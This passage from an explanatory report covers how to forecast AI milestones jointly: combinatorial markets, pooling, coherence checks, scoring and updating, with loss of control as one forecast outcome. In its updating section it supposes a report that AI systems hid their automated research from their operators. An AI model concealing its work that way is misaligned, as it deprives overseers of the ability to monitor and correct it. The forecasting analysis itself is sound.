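A combinatorial market lets people trade on conditional probabilities in the same way. In the earlier invented example, automated research had a 60% chance, and rapid growth had a 30% chance if research was automated and a 2% chance if it wasn't. If a trader raises the 30% to 50%, the market automatically raises the overall chance of growth from 18.8% to 30.8%. If someone else then raises the chance of automated research to 80%, the chance of growth becomes 40.4%. Linked forecasts within the market can't be inconsistent because its prices always follow the rules of probability.

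A hundred yes-or-no events have about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to store, so Hanson's group used a Bayesian network. For example, if 1,000 events form a single chain, the market needs to store only 1,999 probabilities. In *Announcing*, Hanson wrote that the software could calculate prices exactly when the network was close to a tree, with few loops.

The group built two such markets with money from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. DAGGRE ran from September 2011 to May 2013 and covered world events, with about 100 questions at a time and 300 users a month. Its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology, with plans for about ten times as many questions and users. IARPA funded SciCast through its *ForeST* programme, which aimed to forecast major scientific and technical milestones, so SciCast was close to what a joint forecast of AI milestones needs.

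According to George Mason University's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts Science and Technology Events and Innovations* (2014), the method did 40% better than a simple average of forecasts in a two-year test on geopolitical questions. This doesn't show how much the links helped, because the market also gave successful forecasters more points and therefore more influence, which could improve accuracy by itself.

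SciCast was on hiatus by January 2016 after losing its main funding, and a hoped-for sponsor had not come forward, according to Wikipedia's *SciCast*. By 2018, only a demonstration site remained (Twardy, 2018). The design needs a sponsor because the market maker pays traders for improving its prices. It also needs people to build the network and others who care about obscure links. A commercial market can earn more from heavy trading on elections and sport.

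AI traders could make such markets more practical. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes prediction markets growing into a multi-billion-dollar industry in 2026 while AI systems earned large profits on them. An AI could easily check thousands of linked prices that no person would bother with, but it would still have no reason to tie up money for a decade at a poor return.

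### Outcomes after which nobody is paid

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that, by the end of 2033, US output per person would grow by at least 15% within a year. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) specifies that growth is measured from the previous peak, that only human beings count in the population, and that payments are adjusted for inflation. No one holds the stakes, so the winners depend on the losers to pay.

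Those odds imply a 20% chance of explosive growth among futures in which the bet can be paid. Suppose a person gives explosive growth a 25% chance, made up of 20 points for growth under human control and 5 for growth after a loss of control, when nobody honours bets. Growth then happens in 20 / 95 ≈ 21% of the futures in which the bet settles, so the person would bet as if the chance were 21%. Money may also be worth less to a winner who is already rich from the boom, and adjusting for inflation doesn't correct for that.

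Prediction markets give traders no incentive to bet on human extinction. Someone who gives it a 10% chance has no reason to pay even one cent for a contract that pays out only when everyone is dead, so a low market price is not evidence of low risk. On Metaculus, the forecast in October 2026 was a 1% chance of extinction within five years of AGI. This is slightly more informative, because forecasters there risk no money and may simply give their honest view, but none of them could collect points for predicting extinction correctly.

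A sceptic could instead pay first, giving a pessimist $100 today in return for $200 in 2035. The pessimist can then spend the money before the disaster they expect. But the arrangement is also a loan at about 8% a year, so the terms partly reflect how much the pessimist wants to borrow.

### Rules for reading platform numbers

- **Read the conditions for settling the question, not just its title.** A forum post, *Forecasting AGI*, points out that OpenAI might announce AGI as marketing, so a correct price for the announcement would overstate the chance of AGI itself. Manifold's *Within how many years after AGI has been achieved* asks when US GDP will double without adjusting for inflation. With 2% growth and 2% inflation, that takes less than 18 years even without AI.
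- **Look at how many people took part and how much they staked.** A price that someone could move for 20 cents is one person's opinion.
- **Compare the early end of the forecast with today's date.** If much of the probability is on dates that have passed, find out whether the question is waiting to be settled or people have stopped updating.
- **Check related answers against each other.** In February 2026, Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* had a price of 1.3% for "before 2025" and 1.2% for "before 2026", which is impossible because the later deadline includes the earlier one.
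- **Find the parent's probability before using a conditional forecast.** Below 10%, ignore a market's conditional price. Above that, consider how long traders must wait for their money.
- **Use a platform's delay or "which first" question where one exists.** Don't subtract one median date from another.
- **Ask who could collect if the event happened.** For loss of control, use forecasts from people whose reward doesn't depend on being paid afterwards.

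## Combining, checking, scoring and updating joint forecasts

An official may have joint forecasts from several people, a simulation model and a few platforms. Averaging the chance of each milestone separately, then calculating the chances of combinations from those averages, discards the dependence within each forecast. It also hides what the forecasters' disagreement implies about dependence.

### Pool whole forecasts

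Suppose two people forecast whether milestones A and B will arrive by 2035. One expects fast AI progress and gives each milestone a 90% chance. The other expects slow progress and gives each a 10% chance. Both treat the milestones as independent.

| | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | B if A happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-progress forecaster | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Slow-progress forecaster | 1% | 9% | 9% | 81% | 10% |
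| Average of the whole forecasts | 41% | 9% | 9% | 41% | 82% |
| Average for each milestone, then independence | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The last two rows both give A and B a 50% chance each, but they differ in almost everything else. In the pooled forecast, A's arrival raises the chance of B from 50% to 82%, although both forecasters consider A and B independent.

The 82% makes sense for an official who doesn't know which forecaster is right about the pace of AI progress. A is nine times as likely to arrive if the fast-progress forecaster is right, so after A arrives, the official should give that forecaster 90% of the weight. The chance of B is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%.

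But the dependence could also come from who happened to be on the panel. Perhaps the first forecaster is optimistic about A because of new algorithms and about B because of relaxed regulators. Being right about algorithms is little evidence of being right about regulators. If two more people joined, one giving A 90% and B 10% and the other the reverse, the four forecasts would average to a 25% chance of both, and the dependence would disappear. So it is worth asking forecasters why they gave their answers, and whether A's arrival would change their minds about AI progress in general. A good joint forecast from one person should already include that person's uncertainty about the pace of AI progress.

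Averaging the answers to "If A happens, how likely is B?" gives 50%, not 82%. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) compares averaging, known as the linear pool, with a logarithmic pool, which takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each combination and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here every combination has a geometric mean of 9%, so each ends up at 25%. If everyone agrees that two events are independent, the logarithmic pool always keeps them independent when they are the only events, but it may not when a third event depends on both. It also has the advantage of giving the same answer whether people learn that A has happened before or after pooling.

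It has drawbacks, though. If anyone gives a combination a probability of zero, the pooled probability is also zero. Pooling the chances of "only A" and "both" and then adding them can give a different answer from pooling the chance of A directly. No formula avoids both inconsistencies unless it copies one member of the panel. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), some statisticians think this hardly matters, because a pooled forecast isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one.

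For AI milestones, the linear pool of whole forecasts is the better default. It keeps each forecaster's view as a possible future, which the official needs in case one forecaster turns out to be right. Pooling is also easy with simulated futures, because it only means putting everyone's futures in one file.

Whole forecasts also help in deciding whom to trust. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives an example in which someone asks two professors an extra question, whether Richard Nixon is an extraterrestrial, and plans to ignore any professor who thinks it possible. Averaging only the answers of interest would lose that information. Similarly, a forecaster might give some chance to machines reaching research parity without research adequacy, which the definitions rule out. That forecaster has probably misread a question, so their other answers should be checked too.

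### Five checks, in order

Each forecaster's answers should pass these checks before anyone pools them:

1. **Bounds.** The chance of both milestones can't exceed the chance of either one, or fall below the sum of their chances minus 100%.
2. **Nesting.** A milestone can't be more likely than one it implies, or more likely by 2035 than by 2040.
3. **Averaging.** The conditional answers, weighted by the chance of each condition, must average to the unconditional one.
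4. **Cycles.** In any one history, at most two of "A before B", "B before C" and "C before A" can be true. Their probabilities therefore can't add up to more than 200%.
5. **Totals.** For each pair, "A first", "B first", "same year" and "neither" must add up to 100%.

The fourth check is easy to apply too strictly. Suppose a forecaster thinks the orders ABC, BCA and CAB are equally likely. A before B, B before C, and C before A then each have a probability of two-thirds. These probabilities are coherent, even though they look circular, because they add up to 200%, the maximum possible. Answers of 75%, 70% and 65% would be incoherent because they add up to 210%.

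Here is a set of answers about automated research (R) and rapid growth (G) that fails the other four checks:

| Question, by the end of 2040 unless stated | First answer | Repaired answer |
|---|---|---|
| R happens | 70% | 70% |
| G happens | 30% | 41% |
| G happens by the end of 2035 | 32% | 32% |
| Both happen | 35% | 35% |
| G happens if R does | 50% | 50% |
| G happens if R doesn't | 20% | 20% |
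| R comes first | 60% | 58% |
| G comes first | 15% | 13% |
| Same year | 5% | 5% |
| Neither happens | 30% | 24% |

The 30% forecast for growth causes three of the failures. It is lower than the chance of both milestones and lower than the chance of growth five years earlier, and the conditional answers have a weighted average of 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%. Raising it to 41% fixes all three. A forecaster who was sure of the 30% would have to change at least three other answers.

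The order answers added up to 110%. Once the chance of growth is set at 41%, the chance of neither milestone must be 100% − (70% + 41% − 35%) = 24%. The forecaster then lowers the chances of R first and G first to bring the total to 100%.

Passing every check shows only that a forecast doesn't contradict itself. A forecast that puts the chance of automated research by 2100 at 1% could pass them all.

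### Scoring combinations and orders

Forecasters do best on average under a proper scoring rule by reporting what they really believe. In the scores below, lower is better.

The logarithmic score is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the combination that happened. Lower scores are better. In the earlier table for automated research, rapid growth and loss of control (C), the probability that only automated research happens by 2035 is 38.6%. If that is the outcome, the table scores 0.95. A forecast with the same probability for each milestone but no dependence between them gives this outcome 46%, so it scores better, at 0.78. If automated research and rapid growth both happen without loss of control, the table scores better, at 1.82 compared with 2.24.

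Even if the table's probabilities were exactly right, the rival would beat it in 40% of futures. The table's average advantage is only about 0.09. That advantage would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling skill from luck, after roughly 55 separate sets of three such events, but the real milestones will provide only one set.

The logarithmic score gives no credit for a near miss. If rapid growth arrives in January 2036, the forecast scores the same as if it never arrives. A forecast that assigns zero probability to something that happens gets an infinitely bad score.

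To score the order of two milestones, a forecaster can use the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each outcome's probability and its result (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). The repaired forecast above scores 0.25 if R comes first and 1.15 if G does. The score is the same whether the lead was one year or twenty. Three milestones give three pairwise scores, but these aren't independent tests, because the order of two pairs often determines the order of the third.

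### Scoring dates

Two other scores use the dates themselves. Treat each simulated future as a point on a map, with A's date measured along one side and B's along the other. The energy score is

(average distance from the forecast's futures to what happened) − ½ × (average distance between two of the forecast's futures).

The variogram score looks only at the gap between milestones. For each pair it is

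(|actual gap|^*p* − average of |forecast gap|^*p*)²,

where a smaller *p* reduces the influence of very long gaps. Suppose A arrives in 2032 and B in 2034. These are the scores for four forecasts, with *p* = 1 and the futures in each forecast equally likely:

| Forecast (A, B) | Energy | Variogram | Brier score for order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked: (2030, 2032) or (2040, 2042) | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Same dates, unlinked: all four combinations | 3.4 | 16 | 0.125 |
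| Linked, but 20 years too late | 29.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linked, but in the wrong order: (2032, 2030) or (2042, 2040) | 4.3 | 0 | 2 |

The variogram score detects the missing link in the second row, but not the 20-year error or the reversed order. The energy score heavily penalises the 20-year error but gives the unlinked forecast a slightly better score than the linked one, even though the linked forecast predicted the actual gap exactly. The Brier score detects the wrong order but not the late dates. It makes sense to report all three.

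Researchers disagree about how badly the energy score measures dependence. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, cite an earlier simulation in which treating perfectly correlated variables as uncorrelated changed the score by only 7%. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, argue that the percentage change is the wrong measure of how well a score identifies the better forecast. They have a point, since a small difference can still be reliable if the score varies little from case to case. In Alexander and colleagues' own tests, based on commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates, the variogram score with *p* = 0.5 did best overall. But those tests could use thousands of simulated days, while forecasts of AI milestones can be scored against only one history.

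*Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026), a study of forecasts for many locations at once, provides a simple test of whether a score measures dependence. Applied to milestones, the test is to shuffle each milestone's dates separately among the simulated futures and score the forecast again. Shuffling leaves every marginal forecast unchanged but breaks the links between milestones. The second row of the table is a shuffled version of the first. If shuffling hardly changes a score, a good result on that score is no evidence that the forecaster got the dependence right.

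### Milestones that have not happened yet

At any scoring date, some milestones will not have happened yet. Leaving them out would reward people who forecast everything early, because their false alarms would never count against them. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) instead cuts off the forecast at the same date as the record. Statisticians call a date "censored" when they know only that it lies beyond the cut-off.

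If rapid growth hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, a forecaster's logarithmic score is −ln of the probability they gave to it arriving later or never. A forecaster who gave growth a 30% chance by 2030 scores 0.36, and one who gave it 60% scores 0.92. Two people who both gave 30% get the same score even if one expects growth in 2035 and the other in 2070, which is right because nothing observed so far distinguishes their forecasts.

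The energy score works similarly for several milestones. Suppose research is automated in 2030 and growth hasn't followed by the end of 2032. The scorer changes every date after 2032 to 2032, both in the record and in the forecast's futures. Futures of (2030, 2035) and (2030, 2060) both become (2030, 2032), so the score can't yet distinguish a five-year delay from a thirty-year one.

The method assumes that the cut-off carries no information about when the milestone would have arrived. A scoring date chosen in advance meets this condition, but a record that stops because people lost control of AI does not, since that event could have prevented or caused rapid growth. "Loss of control ended the record" should therefore be a separate outcome with its own probability.

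Badly written questions also cause a loss of data. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. If annulments are independent, a set of three linked questions has about a 22% chance of losing at least one.

### Reciprocal scoring

Some forecasts can't be scored against events, because their condition never comes true or because nobody would be left to score them. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a proper scoring rule can still work when the chance of being scored is small, because multiplying every reward by the same chance leaves the best answer unchanged. That doesn't help with a catastrophe that would leave nobody to do the scoring, because the chance of being scored then depends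 on the outcome.

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and be accurate, the best strategy is to work out the true answer. Forecasters get feedback within days, and the method works even for conditions that never come true. For example, one team could predict another's answer to "How likely is rapid growth by 2035 if AI does *not* take over AI research?"

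The researchers tested the idea on 1,284 online participants, who forecast things like Covid cases, the weather and oil prices about four weeks ahead. They told one group that bonuses would depend on accuracy, another that bonuses would depend on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that winners would be drawn at random. Errors are in standard deviations from the third group's average, and lower is better.

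| Group | Median error, central forecast | Median error, full range |
|---|---|---|
| Random bonus | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Bonus for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Bonus for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on central forecasts and slightly worse on the full range. This is encouraging but far from a test of AI forecasts for 2050. Lehmann also notes that participants were predicting the forecasts of a separate panel of superforecasters rather than those of a group like themselves, and may have assumed that the panel would be nearly right. He reviewed more than 25 such methods, found the evidence for them limited and generally weak, and doesn't yet recommend using them in policy.

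Karger and colleagues discuss several ways the method can fail. People may copy a bias they expect in the other team, put in little effort or collude with a friend on the other team. They also have a reason to ignore private information, because a forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language gains nothing by using it if the other team hasn't seen it. To address this, the researchers suggest large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it.

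Large teams don't help when everyone shares the same mistake. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. For AI, the choice of group could matter more than what the forecasters know. In METR's pilot survey, the experts thought extreme events far more likely than the superforecasters did. A superforecaster rewarded for matching other superforecasters would therefore have an incentive to give a very low probability, even if the experts had privately convinced them. Reciprocal scoring is useful for getting people to think carefully about questions that can't be scored against outcomes, but a good reciprocal score shows only that a forecaster predicted the group's opinion well, which is indirect evidence about the future.

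### Judging skill on nearer questions

Transformative AI milestones happen at most once, so no forecaster will have a track record on them. Forecasters can instead be judged on nearer events that are linked to each other in similar ways, such as AI companies' revenue and layoffs in particular jobs.

Forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions has so far provided little evidence about distant risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve from its 2022 tournament on existential risk. Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risks. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the group's median, however, improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Many of the questions had nothing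 to do with AI, and none tested a joint forecast.

Still, four of the AI results show why joint forecasts matter. Superforecasters had given AI's eventual results on three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If these results were independent, the chance of all four was about 1 in 32,000. If unexpectedly fast AI progress could produce all four, the chance might have been as high as 2.3%. The individual forecasts are equally wrong either way, but a forecaster who saw the link would have been much less surprised by the second, third and fourth results. Counting the four misses as independent failures would also be a mistake.

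Karger and colleagues propose choosing nearer-term questions by their "evidence ratio". This is the difference between the average forecasts of a later event with and without an early event, divided by how much forecasters still disagree once they know whether the early event happened. In their example, growth above 15% by 2045 has a 45% chance if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030 and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If forecasts had a standard deviation of 10 points in each case, the ratio would be 3.5. A question about whether the Red Sox win the World Series would have a ratio of zero, because the result wouldn't change the average growth forecast.

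Finding enough questions has become easier. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions and resolve them a few months later, with an estimated error rate of about 5%. They removed questions that were too similar, because correlated outcomes provide less evidence about a forecaster's general accuracy. A test of joint forecasting instead needs sets of deliberately linked questions, with the sets as unrelated to one another as possible. Fifty or sixty sets might be enough to detect dependence as strong as that in the R, G, C table. Good results would show that a forecaster can judge links of this kind, but the links between the largest milestones could be different.

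### Updating when a milestone arrives

Once R has happened, the forecaster deletes the rows of the R, G, C table in which R doesn't happen and divides the remaining probabilities by 60%, the earlier probability of R. The chance of rapid growth by 2035 rises from 18.8% to (1.8% + 16.2%) / 60% = 30%, and the chance of loss of control rises from 5.6% to 8.6%.

The 30% is an average over all the dates on which R might arrive, so the actual date carries more information. An early arrival leaves more time for growth to follow before 2035 and suggests that AI progress is fast. Suppose R is equally likely to arrive in 2027–31 or 2032–35, and the forecaster gives the chances in the third and fourth rows here:

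| News | Rapid growth by 2035 | Loss of control by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| R happens, date not considered | 30% | 8.6% |
| R happens in 2027–31 | 50% | 12% |
| R happens in 2032–35 | 10% | 5.2% |
| R has not happened by the end of 2031 | 5.4% | 2.8% |

If R arrived in 2029, an official who looked up "growth if R" would plan for a 30% chance of rapid growth, even though the forecaster's own answers imply 50%.

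R's absence is also evidence. If R has not arrived by the end of 2031, the futures with an early R are ruled out. Of the remaining 70%, 30 points have a late R and 40 have none, so the chance of growth falls to (0.3 × 10% + 0.4 × 2%) / 0.7 ≈ 5.4%. Forecasters often forget this update because the news doesn't report that a milestone has failed to arrive for another year.

A lack of public evidence that the milestone has arrived counts for less if a company could be hiding it. If half of all early arrivals would still be secret at the end of 2031, this lack of evidence lowers the chance of growth only to about 13% and the chance of loss of control only to 4.4%.

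Most news changes the chance of a milestone without settling whether it will happen. If a report raises the chance of R from 60% to 80%, the forecaster can keep the conditional probabilities and reweight them, which gives 24.4% for growth and 7.1% for loss of control. This is valid only if the report bears on growth and loss of control solely through R. A report that AI systems had hidden their automated research from their operators would also bear directly on loss of control, so reweighting would not be enough. Some impressive news, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, should barely change the forecast of which milestone comes next.

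### A format for publishing a joint forecast

A published forecast should let readers recover any combination, order or delay, and score it later. It needs:

- **Definitions.** Each milestone's exact conditions, its clock (existence, public evidence, use or statistics), its deadline, and who settles disputes.
- **Assumptions.** For example, whether the forecast supposes that no government slows AI down.
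- **A summary.** The chance of each milestone by several dates, the chance of never, and the four order probabilities for each pair.
- **A table of combinations.** Rare ones need their own probabilities. Rapid growth and loss of control without automated research had a 0.016% chance in the earlier table, so a file of 1,000 simulated futures would probably contain no examples and would wrongly imply that it was impossible.
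- **The simulated futures.** One row for each future, kept separate by forecaster or model so that readers can change the weights.
- **A scoring plan.** The scores and the dates for calculating them, fixed in advance.
- **A change log.** What changed, when, and whether it was a probability, a conditional answer or a definition.

The file of futures might begin like this:

| Source | Weight | Automated research | Rapid growth | Loss of control |
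|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 1 | 2029 | 2034 | Never |
| Forecaster 1 | 1 | 2031 | Never | 2033 |
| Forecaster 2 | 1 | 2046 | 2058 | Never |
| Simulation | 0.5 | 2028 | Unknown | 2030 |

*Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) gives formulas for the energy and variogram scores, which anyone can calculate directly from such a file after deciding how to treat "never" and "unknown". The scoring plan should state that decision. The simplest choice is to count "never" as the deadline year, but then a forecast that a milestone will arrive in the final year scores the same as a forecast that it will never arrive.
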